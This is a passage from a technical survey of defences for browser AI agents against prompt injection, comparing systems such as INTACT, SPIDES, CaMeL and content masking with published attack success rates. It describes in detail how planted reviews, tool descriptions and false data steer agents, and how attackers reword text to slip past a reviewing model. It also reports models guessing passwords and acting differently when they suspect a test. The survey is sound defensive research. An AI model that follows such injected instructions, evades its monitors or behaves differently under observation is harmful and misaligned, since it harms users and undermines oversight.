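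The rules identify effects in the browser, such as sending a request or changing the page, but not what a request does on the site, such as buying something or deleting an account. Iqbal leaves that to a separate layer. A sitemap like the one in *ceLLMate* could provide the missing information.

INTACT's main protection is that the planner receives only one page element at a time, together with the user's request and a list of the operations chosen so far. The list contains no text from other elements. For each element, the planner decides whether the task needs it and, if so, whether to click, type or select. Code attaches the decision to that element, so hostile text in one element cannot cause a click on another. The harness also prompts the user before acting on any element that a third party created or changed.

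Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages, each with one attack inserted, and told the model to obey injected instructions. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planner, and each of those could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

In nearly all the successful attacks, the attacker asked the agent to use the attacker's own form or button. This worked in 132 of 546 cases, often because a "Continue" button looked like a natural next step. Even then, the planner never copied the private text the attacker wanted, because it could not see that text while deciding about the attacker's field. When the attacker asked for a click elsewhere on the page, the agent proposed only eight clicks in 545 attempts, all on the hostile note itself, which was not clickable.

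A language model judged the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable on only 3.7% of tasks, which suggests that INTACT reduces usefulness only slightly. This is weak evidence about finished tasks, because Iqbal did not carry out the plans. The judge was also the same model as the planner, and it could not classify roughly a third of the plans. INTACT's design prevents the planner from comparing values in different elements, so it is poorly suited to tasks such as finding the cheapest item on a page.

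INTACT is also slow. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that making model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The consent requests would be less of a burden, since about 90% of the ordinary tasks would not trigger any. More than half of the tasks that would trigger them involved cookie banners or similar dialogs.

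INTACT and Prismata differ in which content they trust. INTACT assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which would include a product review stored there. The review's text still could not cause a click on another button, but following a link inside the review would not require the user's consent. Prismata would try to label the review as user content.

INTACT also limits what page content can influence, without setting a fixed list of permitted actions. If the planner chose to change the password because of a mistake or a misaligned goal, the harness would allow it, since the password button belongs to the site. Prismata's gate evaluates the button separately from the planner, so it might prevent the change. *ceLLMate* would block the request if the sitemap listed it and the task's policy didn't include it. Of the three, only *ceLLMate* restricts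 a faulty or misaligned planner without relying on another model's interpretation of the page.

### Tools that a page offers to agents

WebMCP would let a page offer agents named tools, which are less ambiguous than clicks. A shop could provide a checkout tool with a description and a list of required inputs, and an agent could call it without searching for the right button. W3C is still drafting the specification.

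The script that registers a tool writes its name and description, which may be false, and every script on the page can use the same tool list. *WebMCP-Phalanx* shows that under the June 2026 draft, an advertiser's script could remove a shop's checkout tool or replace it with its own. A script could also describe a tool as only reading data when the tool also sends that data elsewhere.

To prevent tools from being replaced, *WebMCP-Phalanx* has the browser give each script an unforgeable credential when the script registers a tool. The script must present this credential to change or remove the tool. This reduced the number of successful replacement and removal attacks from 20 out of 20 to none.

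The credential proves that the same script still controls the tool, but not that the script is honest. The browser issues credentials to both the shop's script and the advertiser's. The paper therefore recommends that the browser identify each tool's script reliably and that sites declare which scripts they trust, but neither addition has been tested.

Credentials offer limited protection when the hostile instructions are inside a tool that the attacker registered legitimately. Researchers tested several defences against this kind of attack, with 80 runs for each combination.

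| Defence | Successful attacks through tool descriptions | Successful attacks through tool results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Browser's trust labels alone | 71 | 38 |
| Removing the text without reading it | 25 | 2 |
| A second model that reads the text but cannot call tools | 0 | 2 |

The trust labels barely helped because the attacker's tool had a valid credential and so received a good label. Removing the tool's description worked poorly when the tool's name suited the task. In a further test of this defence, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with irrelevant names and 70% of the time with names that suggested an essential step. The second model stopped every description attack without a statistically significant loss of completed tasks.

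The defence mostly failed against an attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could see which attempts worked. This attacker got past it with 15 of 16 descriptions, usually after one rewrite, by moving the persuasive part into the tool's name. *WebMCP-Phalanx* proposes delaying all tool calls until the names and descriptions have passed inspection, but does not test this. The rule against replacing another script's tool is more dependable because it does not require a model to recognise hostile text.

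An agent can still follow a hostile tool's instructions after the tool is removed, because they remain in the agent's history. In one test, a tool's result told the agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool only reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 70%. The attack stopped working when *WebMCP-Phalanx* also withdrew trust from the tool's earlier results.

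The system also monitors what tools do while they run. If a supposedly read-only tool sends data to an outside server, the system removes the tool's trusted label, but only after the data has left. Checking the request before the browser sends it, as *ceLLMate* does, would be safer. The results come from a JavaScript prototype, so full protection would require browser makers to build the credentials into the browser.

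### Harm within the task's permissions

The permissions a task needs can be enough for an attacker. In the GitLab test, one task was to post the comment "we are working on it" under an issue. The policy had to allow comments, and *ceLLMate* does not check their content. A misled planner could insult the project's owner or post private information from another page it was allowed to read. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on a Reddit-like site because most of them used permitted comments for phishing or harassment.

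A narrower policy would prevent some of this. Since the user supplied the exact comment, the harness could allow only that text and one submission. But if the user asks the agent to read a discussion and write a helpful reply, nobody can specify the reply in advance. Hiding other people's comments from the agent would make the task impossible, because the reply depends on them.

Prismata has the same difficulty with tasks that require both reading untrusted content and acting on it. Villa and colleagues suggest passing such work to a separate, isolated agent but leave this to future research. INTACT would let the planner type into the reply box, because the box belongs to the site and the user asked for a reply. Likewise, in the shop example, these controls could stop the agent from changing the password but not from buying worse headphones within the spending limit.

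Whether a permitted comment is harmful can depend on where its contents came from. An agent that posts an access token under an issue gives strangers access to the project, but it uses the same button and permission, and sends the same kind of request, as when it posts a public bug number in the course of ordinary work.

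## Controls that track what has influenced an action

In information-flow control, the harness labels data as the agent reads it and keeps the labels attached as the data moves, so it can distinguish a secret access token from a public bug number. Before each action, the harness checks whether the destination may receive the data, which guards against exfiltration. It also checks whether untrusted content could have influenced the action, which guards against harmful actions on sites the agent needs for the task.

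### Labels that follow the data

Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls decide who may open a file but not where its contents may go afterwards. Denning's model gives every piece of data a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. When a program combines data from two classes, the result belongs to their join, the least restrictive class that respects the limits on both. For example, a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for both. Any two classes have a join because the classes form a lattice, so the program can always work out the class of combined data. If each step is permitted, any sequence of those steps is too, so the program can check one step at a time.

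Denning also distinguished explicit flows, such as copying a value, from implicit ones. If a program sets *b* to 0 only when *a* is 0, someone who sees *b* may learn something about *a*, although the program copied nothing. Implicit flows are unavoidable in a browser agent, because anything the planner has read may affect which button it proposes. Defences for agents therefore tend to apply a single label to everything the planner has read, without trying to trace each influence inside the model.

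If one label covers the agent's whole context, a single hostile review would make every later action suspect. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context. The planner has tools but receives only trusted input, such as the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, ordinary code fetches the email, stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable, and the code stores the summary in another variable and displays it to the user. Instructions in the email might corrupt the summary, but they never reach a model that can act. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and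 less pleasant to use.

It also has a security flaw, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. Instructions planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planner's steps would run as planned, but the document would go to the attacker.

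In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the planner writes the task as a restricted program, and the system tracks where each value came from. The harness can then block an email if the recipient's address came from an untrusted source. FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) plans one step at a time and hides data only when revealing it would restrict the agent's later actions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also removes the ban on tools for the model that reads untrusted text, because the labels on data can restrict that model's tool calls once it has read something untrusted.

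### Planning a browser task without seeing the page

CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools with a definite purpose. A browser agent normally has to look at the page to choose its next click, which conflicts with keeping the planner away from untrusted text.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent whose planner never sees the screen. The planner writes the whole plan before the task starts, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie banner. A second model then looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark with purpose-built tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

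Planted instructions can't add a step to such a plan, but false information can make the agent take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie pop-up. Most plans include a step for dismissing these pop-ups, so the agent could click the advertisement and land on the attacker's site.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that defences against false data on a screen will have to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. This is probably right for an agent that has only a screenshot, but a harness that can inspect web requests has more evidence. COBRA, a defence described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), uses approved sitemaps to distinguish operations on the same site, much as *ceLLMate* does. How COBRA could check the meaning of free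 text is still an open question. Labels in the page's own code are another source of evidence, and they let the planner see most of the page.

### Untrusted Content Masking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* proposes hiding only the content that a site's owner cannot vouch for, such as reviews, comments and outside sellers' listings. The planner receives a placeholder instead, perhaps labelled "review", along with the page's layout, menus and buttons. The owner marks the untrusted elements in the page's code, and the method assumes the owner is honest.

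Many tasks don't require the hidden text. For example, an agent can sort products by name without reading any reviews. When a task does require it, the planner sends a quarantined model a question about one hidden element and specifies the type of answer. The answer must be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list that the planner supplies. The harness rejects anything else.

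The restriction exists because a free-text answer could carry the attacker's instruction to the planner. A review containing an instruction to visit a malicious site can still make the quarantined model answer "true" when the correct answer is "false", but a truth value or a date can't contain that instruction. The planner doesn't see the quarantined model's written reasoning either. If every untrusted element is labeled correctly, the planner never reads an instruction planted in one, even when the attacker fully controls the quarantined model.

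The quarantined model's answers may still be wrong. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a code repository called "dotfiles". Users choose repository names, so the page hides them from the planner, which asks the quarantined model about each repository in turn until it answers "true". If the model wrongly answers "true" for an attacker's repository, the agent invites the colleague to that one.

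A more serious version would give the attacker access to the user's project. The user asks the agent to add "stefan01" as a developer, and the planner searches for "stefan". An attacker with a longer username beginning with "stefan" might persuade the quarantined model that theirs is the right account. The attacker would have to predict the task and the search term, and fit the persuasive text into the username. The researchers found both attacks by simulating an adversary who controls the quarantined model's answers, so the attacks show what a false answer could do but not how easily an attacker could produce one.

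These are cases of the data injection Kim and colleagues described, in which the planner does what the user asked but relies on false information. The masking paper suggests querying all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. It also has the quarantined model read each review separately, so that one hostile review has little effect on an overall rating.

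On ten websites built for the study, three models completed about as many of the 100 tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the median cost. On a working copy of GitLab, masking prevented the models from completing four of the 41 kinds of task because these required free text, such as a contributor's name. Letting the quarantined model return text that the user had approved made these tasks possible.

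The security test used strengthened versions of 12 attacks from the WASP benchmark. These attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately marked the element containing the attack as trusted, the rate rose to 6%. The planner could then read the attack, so the rate stayed low because of the model's own resistance, not the guarantee.

Masking also leaves private data unprotected, because the planner can read an address or a message that the owner considers trustworthy, and no rule limits where it may send that data.

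### How SPIDES labels a page

Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES to protect private data as well, and to deal with the false answers that masking lets through. Every element on a page has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is a set of permitted readers. This set contains the user and any origins allowed to receive the content. For public content, the set includes every origin.

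Operators of sites on the user's trusted list write the labels into their pages' HTML. An unlabelled element takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, because it assumes the user has accounts only on trusted sites.

The harness keeps the same two labels for the planner's context, meaning everything the planner has received so far. The context starts as trusted and public. The masking rule is that the harness hides an element if showing it would tighten either label. It therefore replaces the element with a variable in two cases:

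- The context is trusted and the element is untrusted.
- The context's set of permitted readers is not a subset of the element's set.

On a shop page, the planner can read the product's name and price, but it receives variables in place of a customer's review and the user's saved card. The review is untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read the card details.

The planner can use a variable in two ways. It can pass the variable to a quarantined model, which is enough for summarising reviews for the user. The quarantined model can write free text because the harness stores its output in a new variable that the planner can't see. If the planner's next step depends on a variable's contents, it must request them from the harness.

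Revealing data to the planner adds restrictions to its context. If the planner reads the review, the whole context becomes untrusted. If it reads the card details, only the user and the shop remain permitted readers of the context. These restrictions last for the rest of the task, even if the planner no longer needs what it read. The untrusted label means that the review could have influenced a later action, not that it did.

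### The two rules for actions

SPIDES decides what the agent may do with two rules. Trusted Action holds if neither the planner's context nor the action's inputs contain anything untrusted, including text inside hidden variables. Permitted Flow holds if the destination is a permitted reader of all the data that the action might disclose. For a destination *o*, it requires

*o* ∈ *R*<sub>context</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>inputs</sub>,

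where *R*<sub>context</sub> is the context's set of permitted readers and *R*<sub>inputs</sub> is the set shared by all the variables in the action's inputs.

| What the agent does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reads a page or switches tabs | Always allowed |
| Fills in a field or selects an option without submitting, on any site | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Clicks, submits or opens an address on an untrusted site | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
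| Clicks, submits or opens an address on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| Runs code in the page | Always blocked |

If an action fails its rule, the harness asks the user to approve it. If that action would run code, the harness blocks it instead because it can't determine in advance what the code will do.

SPIDES lets an agent send data if either rule holds, because each one removes a necessary part of the attack. If Trusted Action holds, no untrusted content has influenced the decision, so SPIDES treats it as the user's own and lets the data go anywhere. The agent can therefore enter the user's address on a new courier's site when the user asks. If Trusted Action fails, an attacker may have influenced the decision, but Permitted Flow still prevents the data from reaching an unauthorised site. Filling in a field counts as sending data even before the agent submits the form, because the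 page's scripts can read what the agent types.

Consequential actions, such as placing an order or changing a password, need Trusted Action. Permitted Flow would not protect the user here. It could let a stranger's review trigger a purchase, for example, because the shop may be entitled to know the user's address and card number.

The harness can't always determine which clicks are consequential, or even whether the user is logged in, so SPIDES treats every click on a trusted site as potentially consequential, even on an ordinary link. This is safe but causes unnecessary approval requests once the planner has read something untrusted.

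### The shop example under SPIDES

If the user in the shop example has named a particular model of headphones, the planner doesn't need the reviews, so the hostile instructions in one of them never reach it. The planner finds the headphones, uses the saved address without reading it and places the order. The context stays trusted throughout, so SPIDES doesn't interrupt the user.

Now suppose the user asks for the headphones with the best reviews for running. The planner may have to reveal the reviews to compare them, and revealing the hostile review makes the context untrusted. If the planner then follows the instructions in that review, the rules apply as follows.

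The planner can type the saved address into a public reply because the shop is a permitted reader of the address, which satisfies Permitted Flow. Submitting the reply requires a click on a trusted site, which must also satisfy Trusted Action. That check fails, so the harness prompts the user before the address becomes public. It also prompts the user before the planner changes the shop password or, if the mail site is on the trusted list, opens the user's mail.

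The legitimate order now needs approval too, because the harness can't determine whether the hostile review influenced the choice. The user may receive several approval requests as the planner clicks through the checkout.

SPIDES doesn't address the planner's attempt to add the mail site to the agent's permitted list. Zverev and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the harness, an assumption that a hostile extension could break. SPIDES also has no spending limit. If the planner orders the wrong headphones for $400 before reading anything untrusted, the order breaks neither rule. Stopping it would require a limit on the task's permitted actions, like those in *ceLLMate*.

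Many of the demonstrated thefts would reach the same approval step. In LayerX's puzzle attack, a malicious page redirected the agent to a private GitHub repository. SPIDES checks the immediate target of each action, so the redirect could still happen. But if GitHub were on the trusted list and labelled its private pages, the harness would hide the credentials. Revealing them would limit the context's permitted readers to the user and GitHub, and entering them on the puzzle's page would then fail both rules. Trail of Bits' demonstrated leak through Google searches would fail in the same way, because Google is not a permitted reader of the user's email. These outcomes follow from the rules, but nobody has tested SPIDES on those products.

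### What MicroNet measured

Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called MicroNet because existing benchmarks lacked labels for each element and ordinary tasks that move data between sites. MicroNet has 470 pages across 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The researchers put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled their elements.

The agent has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. Half of the 56 attacks aim to make the agent perform an unauthorised action, and the other half aim to make it leak private data. The attacker plants 29 of the attacks in users' posts, 16 in third-party frames and 11 on sites the attacker runs. The researchers ran everything five times with each of five models, assuming the worst-case adversary described earlier.

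Combining the paper's results for its different groups of tasks and attacks gives the following rates.

| | No defence | SOPGuard | Untrusted Content Masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 82.1% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
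| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| Successful attacks, range across models | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |

SPIDES blocked every attack, but with three of the models its task completion rate was 5 to 11 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. Anthropic's safety filters refused some tasks with credentials or phishing messages in attached documents, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the documents from the planner, so the higher completion rate doesn't show that labels made the model more capable.

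Masking blocked all 50 attacks that used planted instructions, as it was designed to, but the six that used false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The overall success rate of 4.6% to 6.8% is low mainly because MicroNet contains so few false-data attacks. An attacker who knew that a site used masking would always use false data.

SOPGuard, which asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into another, performs worse in this comparison than in its own tests. Half of MicroNet's attacks try to cause unauthorised actions, which SOPGuard was not built to prevent. It also misses leaks within one site, so the attack that copies a private recovery email address into a public profile succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard. SPIDES blocked all 25 because saving the profile required a click that failed Trusted Action.

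SPIDES asked the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard's figure is lower partly because it doesn't check for some attacks. Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences after adding approval requests to the others until they offered the same guarantees as SPIDES. With a limit of eight requests per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking.

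SPIDES can also interrupt users less often than SOPGuard on tasks that legitimately move data between sites. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a speaker by searching another site for the speaker's regular price. SOPGuard prompted the user for approval in all 25 runs because the product name crossed from one origin to another, while SPIDES did so in only four.

The researchers also tested a version of masking in which the quarantined model could write free text, as long as the planner never read it. That version blocked every attack without asking the user anything, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES. Being able to reveal a variable therefore makes SPIDES more useful, but keeping it safe requires asking the user for approval.

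Zverev and colleagues also estimate that SPIDES has model costs of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice those of an unprotected agent.

### How far the result carries over to real sites

The 0% attack success rate follows mainly from the rules, so the experiment is best read as a check that the code enforces them. Zverev and colleagues wrote the defence, the websites, the labels and the attacks. They ran all the defences on the same pages, and one member of the team had also worked on the masking method, which makes a careless comparison less likely. But masking had to run without user-approved text, the option that had recovered its missing tasks on GitLab, while SPIDES could ask the user for help. An independent team might also have included pages that break SPIDES's assumptions.

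One such assumption is that filling in a field has no significant effect until the agent submits it. A shared document that saves and displays text as the user types would violate this assumption. If the document's site were a permitted reader of the user's address, a misled planner could publish the address there without any click that required Trusted Action.

Real websites also don't yet carry the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide, and masking needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of three large sites. A large company could probably manage to write these rules once, but keeping them correct as pages change is harder. Many sites have gaps even in their accessibility labels.

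A missing label can be dangerous because SPIDES treats unlabelled elements on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a shop adds a section for customer questions and forgets to label it, the planner reads any hostile question as trusted text. Treating unlabelled elements as untrusted would be safer, but it would hide most of the page until the operator had labelled it.

Language models could supply some of the labels. In the masking study, a model received pages with all the text removed, so that hostile content could not influence the result, and identified the untrusted parts from the page's structure. It found every type of untrusted element on Reddit but missed roughly 7% of the types on Booking and 10% of those on GitLab. Such labelling would reduce the number of places where an attacker could plant text, but it would not guarantee protection, since an attacker needs only one unlabelled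 place that the planner reads.

The user's list of trusted sites can also fail by being incomplete. If a user leaves their bank off the list, SPIDES treats the account page as public and a click on the transfer button as ordinary sending of data. Permitted Flow holds for public data, so a planner that has read hostile instructions could make a transfer without triggering an approval request. To prevent this, the browser would need to add a site whenever the user creates an account there, or ask the user about it at the first login.

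Sensitive data in the user's request needs separate protection. In MicroNet, the prompt is labeled trusted and public, so if a user typed a card number into it, SPIDES would not stop a misled planner from sending that number to an untrusted site. The researchers avoid this problem by putting login details in separate documents with their own labels, but an ordinary user might paste a password into the chat.

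Permitted readers are whole origins, which is too coarse for sites that many people use. If GitLab is permitted to read an access token, Permitted Flow allows the agent to type the token into any field on GitLab, including a public comment. Trusted Action still requires approval to post the comment if the planner has read untrusted text. If the planner has read only trusted text and mistakenly puts the token in a public comment, neither rule stops it. Origins can also be too fine, because two domains count as different readers even when the same company runs both.

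The 0% also depends on how the user answers approval requests. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who approved every request during ordinary tasks and, during attacks, rejected every request that the attacker had influenced. For the attacks with false data, another language model decided whether the attacker's text had influenced the action. A real user would have to judge this from the approval dialog. In the headphones example, the context would be in the same untrusted state when the harness asked about the public reply, the password change and the legitimate order. A user who approved all three would get no protection from the labels.

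## Controls that rest on judgement: reviewing models, detectors and user approval

SPIDES needs labels that websites don't yet provide and still leaves difficult decisions to the user. The browser agents people can install today rely more on judgement. Their developers train the planner to resist injected instructions, scan pages for them, have a second model review the planner's proposals, or ask the user to approve risky actions. These layers work on any website and can stop a harmful action even on a site that the task requires. But each can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to keep trying until one attack gets past them all.

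### Training against an automated attacker

Developers train planners on examples of prompt injection to teach them to ignore it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model the company built to find new examples. This automated attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful results.

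Some of the resulting attacks lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's published example, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks the system had found and released it to all Atlas users.

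The automated attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning, but it can still miss attacks. Zenity Labs reported its WhatsApp and Amazon attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, soon after the update, which suggests that the new training had not dealt with such attacks.

OpenAI's post compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It doesn't give the success rate of injections before or after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The post is good evidence that automated search finds real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many remain.

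### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for browser use. In July 2026, it reported tests of Claude Opus 5 and three other models in 129 web environments with planted attacks, allowing ten attempts in each. Code in each environment checked whether the attack had succeeded. The models used the browser through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

Each model ran first without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which combines two kinds of detector. Small probes trained on the model's internal activity scan incoming content before the model acts on it, and a classifier then blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous. The table shows the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

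| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack, no safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

More reasoning did not always help. Without extended thinking, the success rate against unprotected Opus 4.8 was only 17.8%.

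Despite its optimistic headline, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so its users are better protected than the test results for unprotected models suggest. But Anthropic gives no browser result for Opus 5 with only the probes, the protection users have when auto mode is off.

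The attacks were also not designed for Opus 5. Anthropic said in May that professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and that it then ran them on other models. The May and July reports give identical rates for unprotected Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic reused the attacks in July. An attacker who could adjust the wording against Opus 5 in auto mode might succeed more often. When Anthropic published the July results, it was still setting up a contest in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

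Even for attacks like these, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

New attacks can make a model look much less safe. Opus 4.8 had a near-zero attack success rate on Anthropic's previous browser test, but the red-teamers' attacks then succeeded in almost a third of attempts when the model had no safeguards. The rates Anthropic published for Claude for Chrome in 2025 are therefore mainly of historical interest. They included 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment.

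Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on one benchmark, mostly when it operated graphical interfaces. A company that runs its agent on a cheaper model may be accepting more risk.

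Newer models may also suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rates will be too low.

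Neither OpenAI's post on Atlas nor Parker's account of Chrome gives a rate to compare with Anthropic's. The nearest comparison is a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. Its 1,130 attacks cover coding, computer use and tool use, and were chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is large, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the result may not hold for complete browser products. Anthropic also cautions that its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because people had attacked that model directly in the competition that supplied the attacks.

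### What repeated attempts add

An average over all attempts can hide the cases that matter most to a persistent attacker, who can keep using a weak case after finding it. In Anthropic's July test of computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about once in every 13 attempts, and Opus 5 resisted every attempt in the other 13 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in roughly two-thirds of the scenarios.

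Detectors may do little against this kind of persistence. With the probes on, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the same test fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and still 57.1% of the time with them.

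Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, because they don't know how the victim's agent is set up and repeated failures may attract attention. That is fair for attacks on a stranger's account, but an attacker can practise on their own account first, as Zenity Labs did with Comet.

Making a detector stricter can also disrupt legitimate tasks. In coding tests with safeguards on, Opus 4.8 was slightly less resistant to attacks than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic considers it a better compromise because it raises fewer false alarms.

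A detector may also miss an attack that looks like a plausible request. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source web agents on pages that used ordinary confidence tricks, such as fake identity checks, urgent deadlines and promised rewards. In one example, a customer survey offers entry to a prize draw and asks for a bank card number. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. All the agents used GPT-4o, an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current products. The tricks are still a concern, because a form that asks for one more detail looks like part of the task.

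### Reviewing each proposed action

A reviewing model can compare the planner's next action with the user's request. Before an unsafe action goes ahead, Wu and colleagues' Supervisor module checks whether the page contradicts information the agent already has, such as a bank's real web address, and whether the action fits the user's goal. Entering a card number, for example, doesn't fit the goal of completing a survey. Supervisor cut attack success by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to running time. If the 78.1% is a relative reduction, about 15% of the attacks would still succeed.

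If a supervisor has to consider the page, hostile text there might influence its decision. Google designed Chrome's User Alignment Critic to avoid this problem. As Parker describes it, the critic is a separate Gemini model that receives only facts about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page content. It checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and proposes another action. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

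In the shop example, the critic could veto opening the user's mail and changing the shop password, because neither action helps order the headphones. It would not need a sitemap or labels from the shop.

A reviewing model might also catch an action that no attacker caused. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A detector for injected instructions would have found none, but a reviewing model could have recognised that the user had not asked for password guessing.

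The critic receives less information about the page than the planner, which limits what it can judge. It can't check whether a product review is honest, so it would probably approve an order for worse headphones within the spending limit. Its decision also depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. Parker doesn't list these facts, but if they include a button's label, an attacker could disguise the action by changing the label, as LayerX did with the Share button.

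Like the gate in Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, the critic evaluates proposals from a planner that a page may have misled. During a shopping task, for example, a request to Amazon's assistant Rufus to place an order might look like a sensible step.

Feedback after a veto helps a well-behaved planner correct a mistake, but it also shows a misled planner what to change. The harness should therefore count the vetoes and decide when to stop the task. In Parker's description, the planner decides whether to return control, even though an attacker may have influenced it.

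Parker gives no success rate for attacks on the critic, either alone or combined with Chrome's other safeguards. Google's automated systems generate malicious test sites and measure how often the attacks succeed after each engineering change, so Google has at least some internal figures. Publishing success rates with the critic on and off would show how much it contributes. Zenity's attacks on Gemini in Chrome got past the browser's safeguards, but they don't show what part the critic played in the failure.

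Chrome also runs an injection detector on every page while the planner works, and blocks actions that are based on content the detector classifies as hostile. Parker acknowledges that the detector can't flag everything.

### Asking the user

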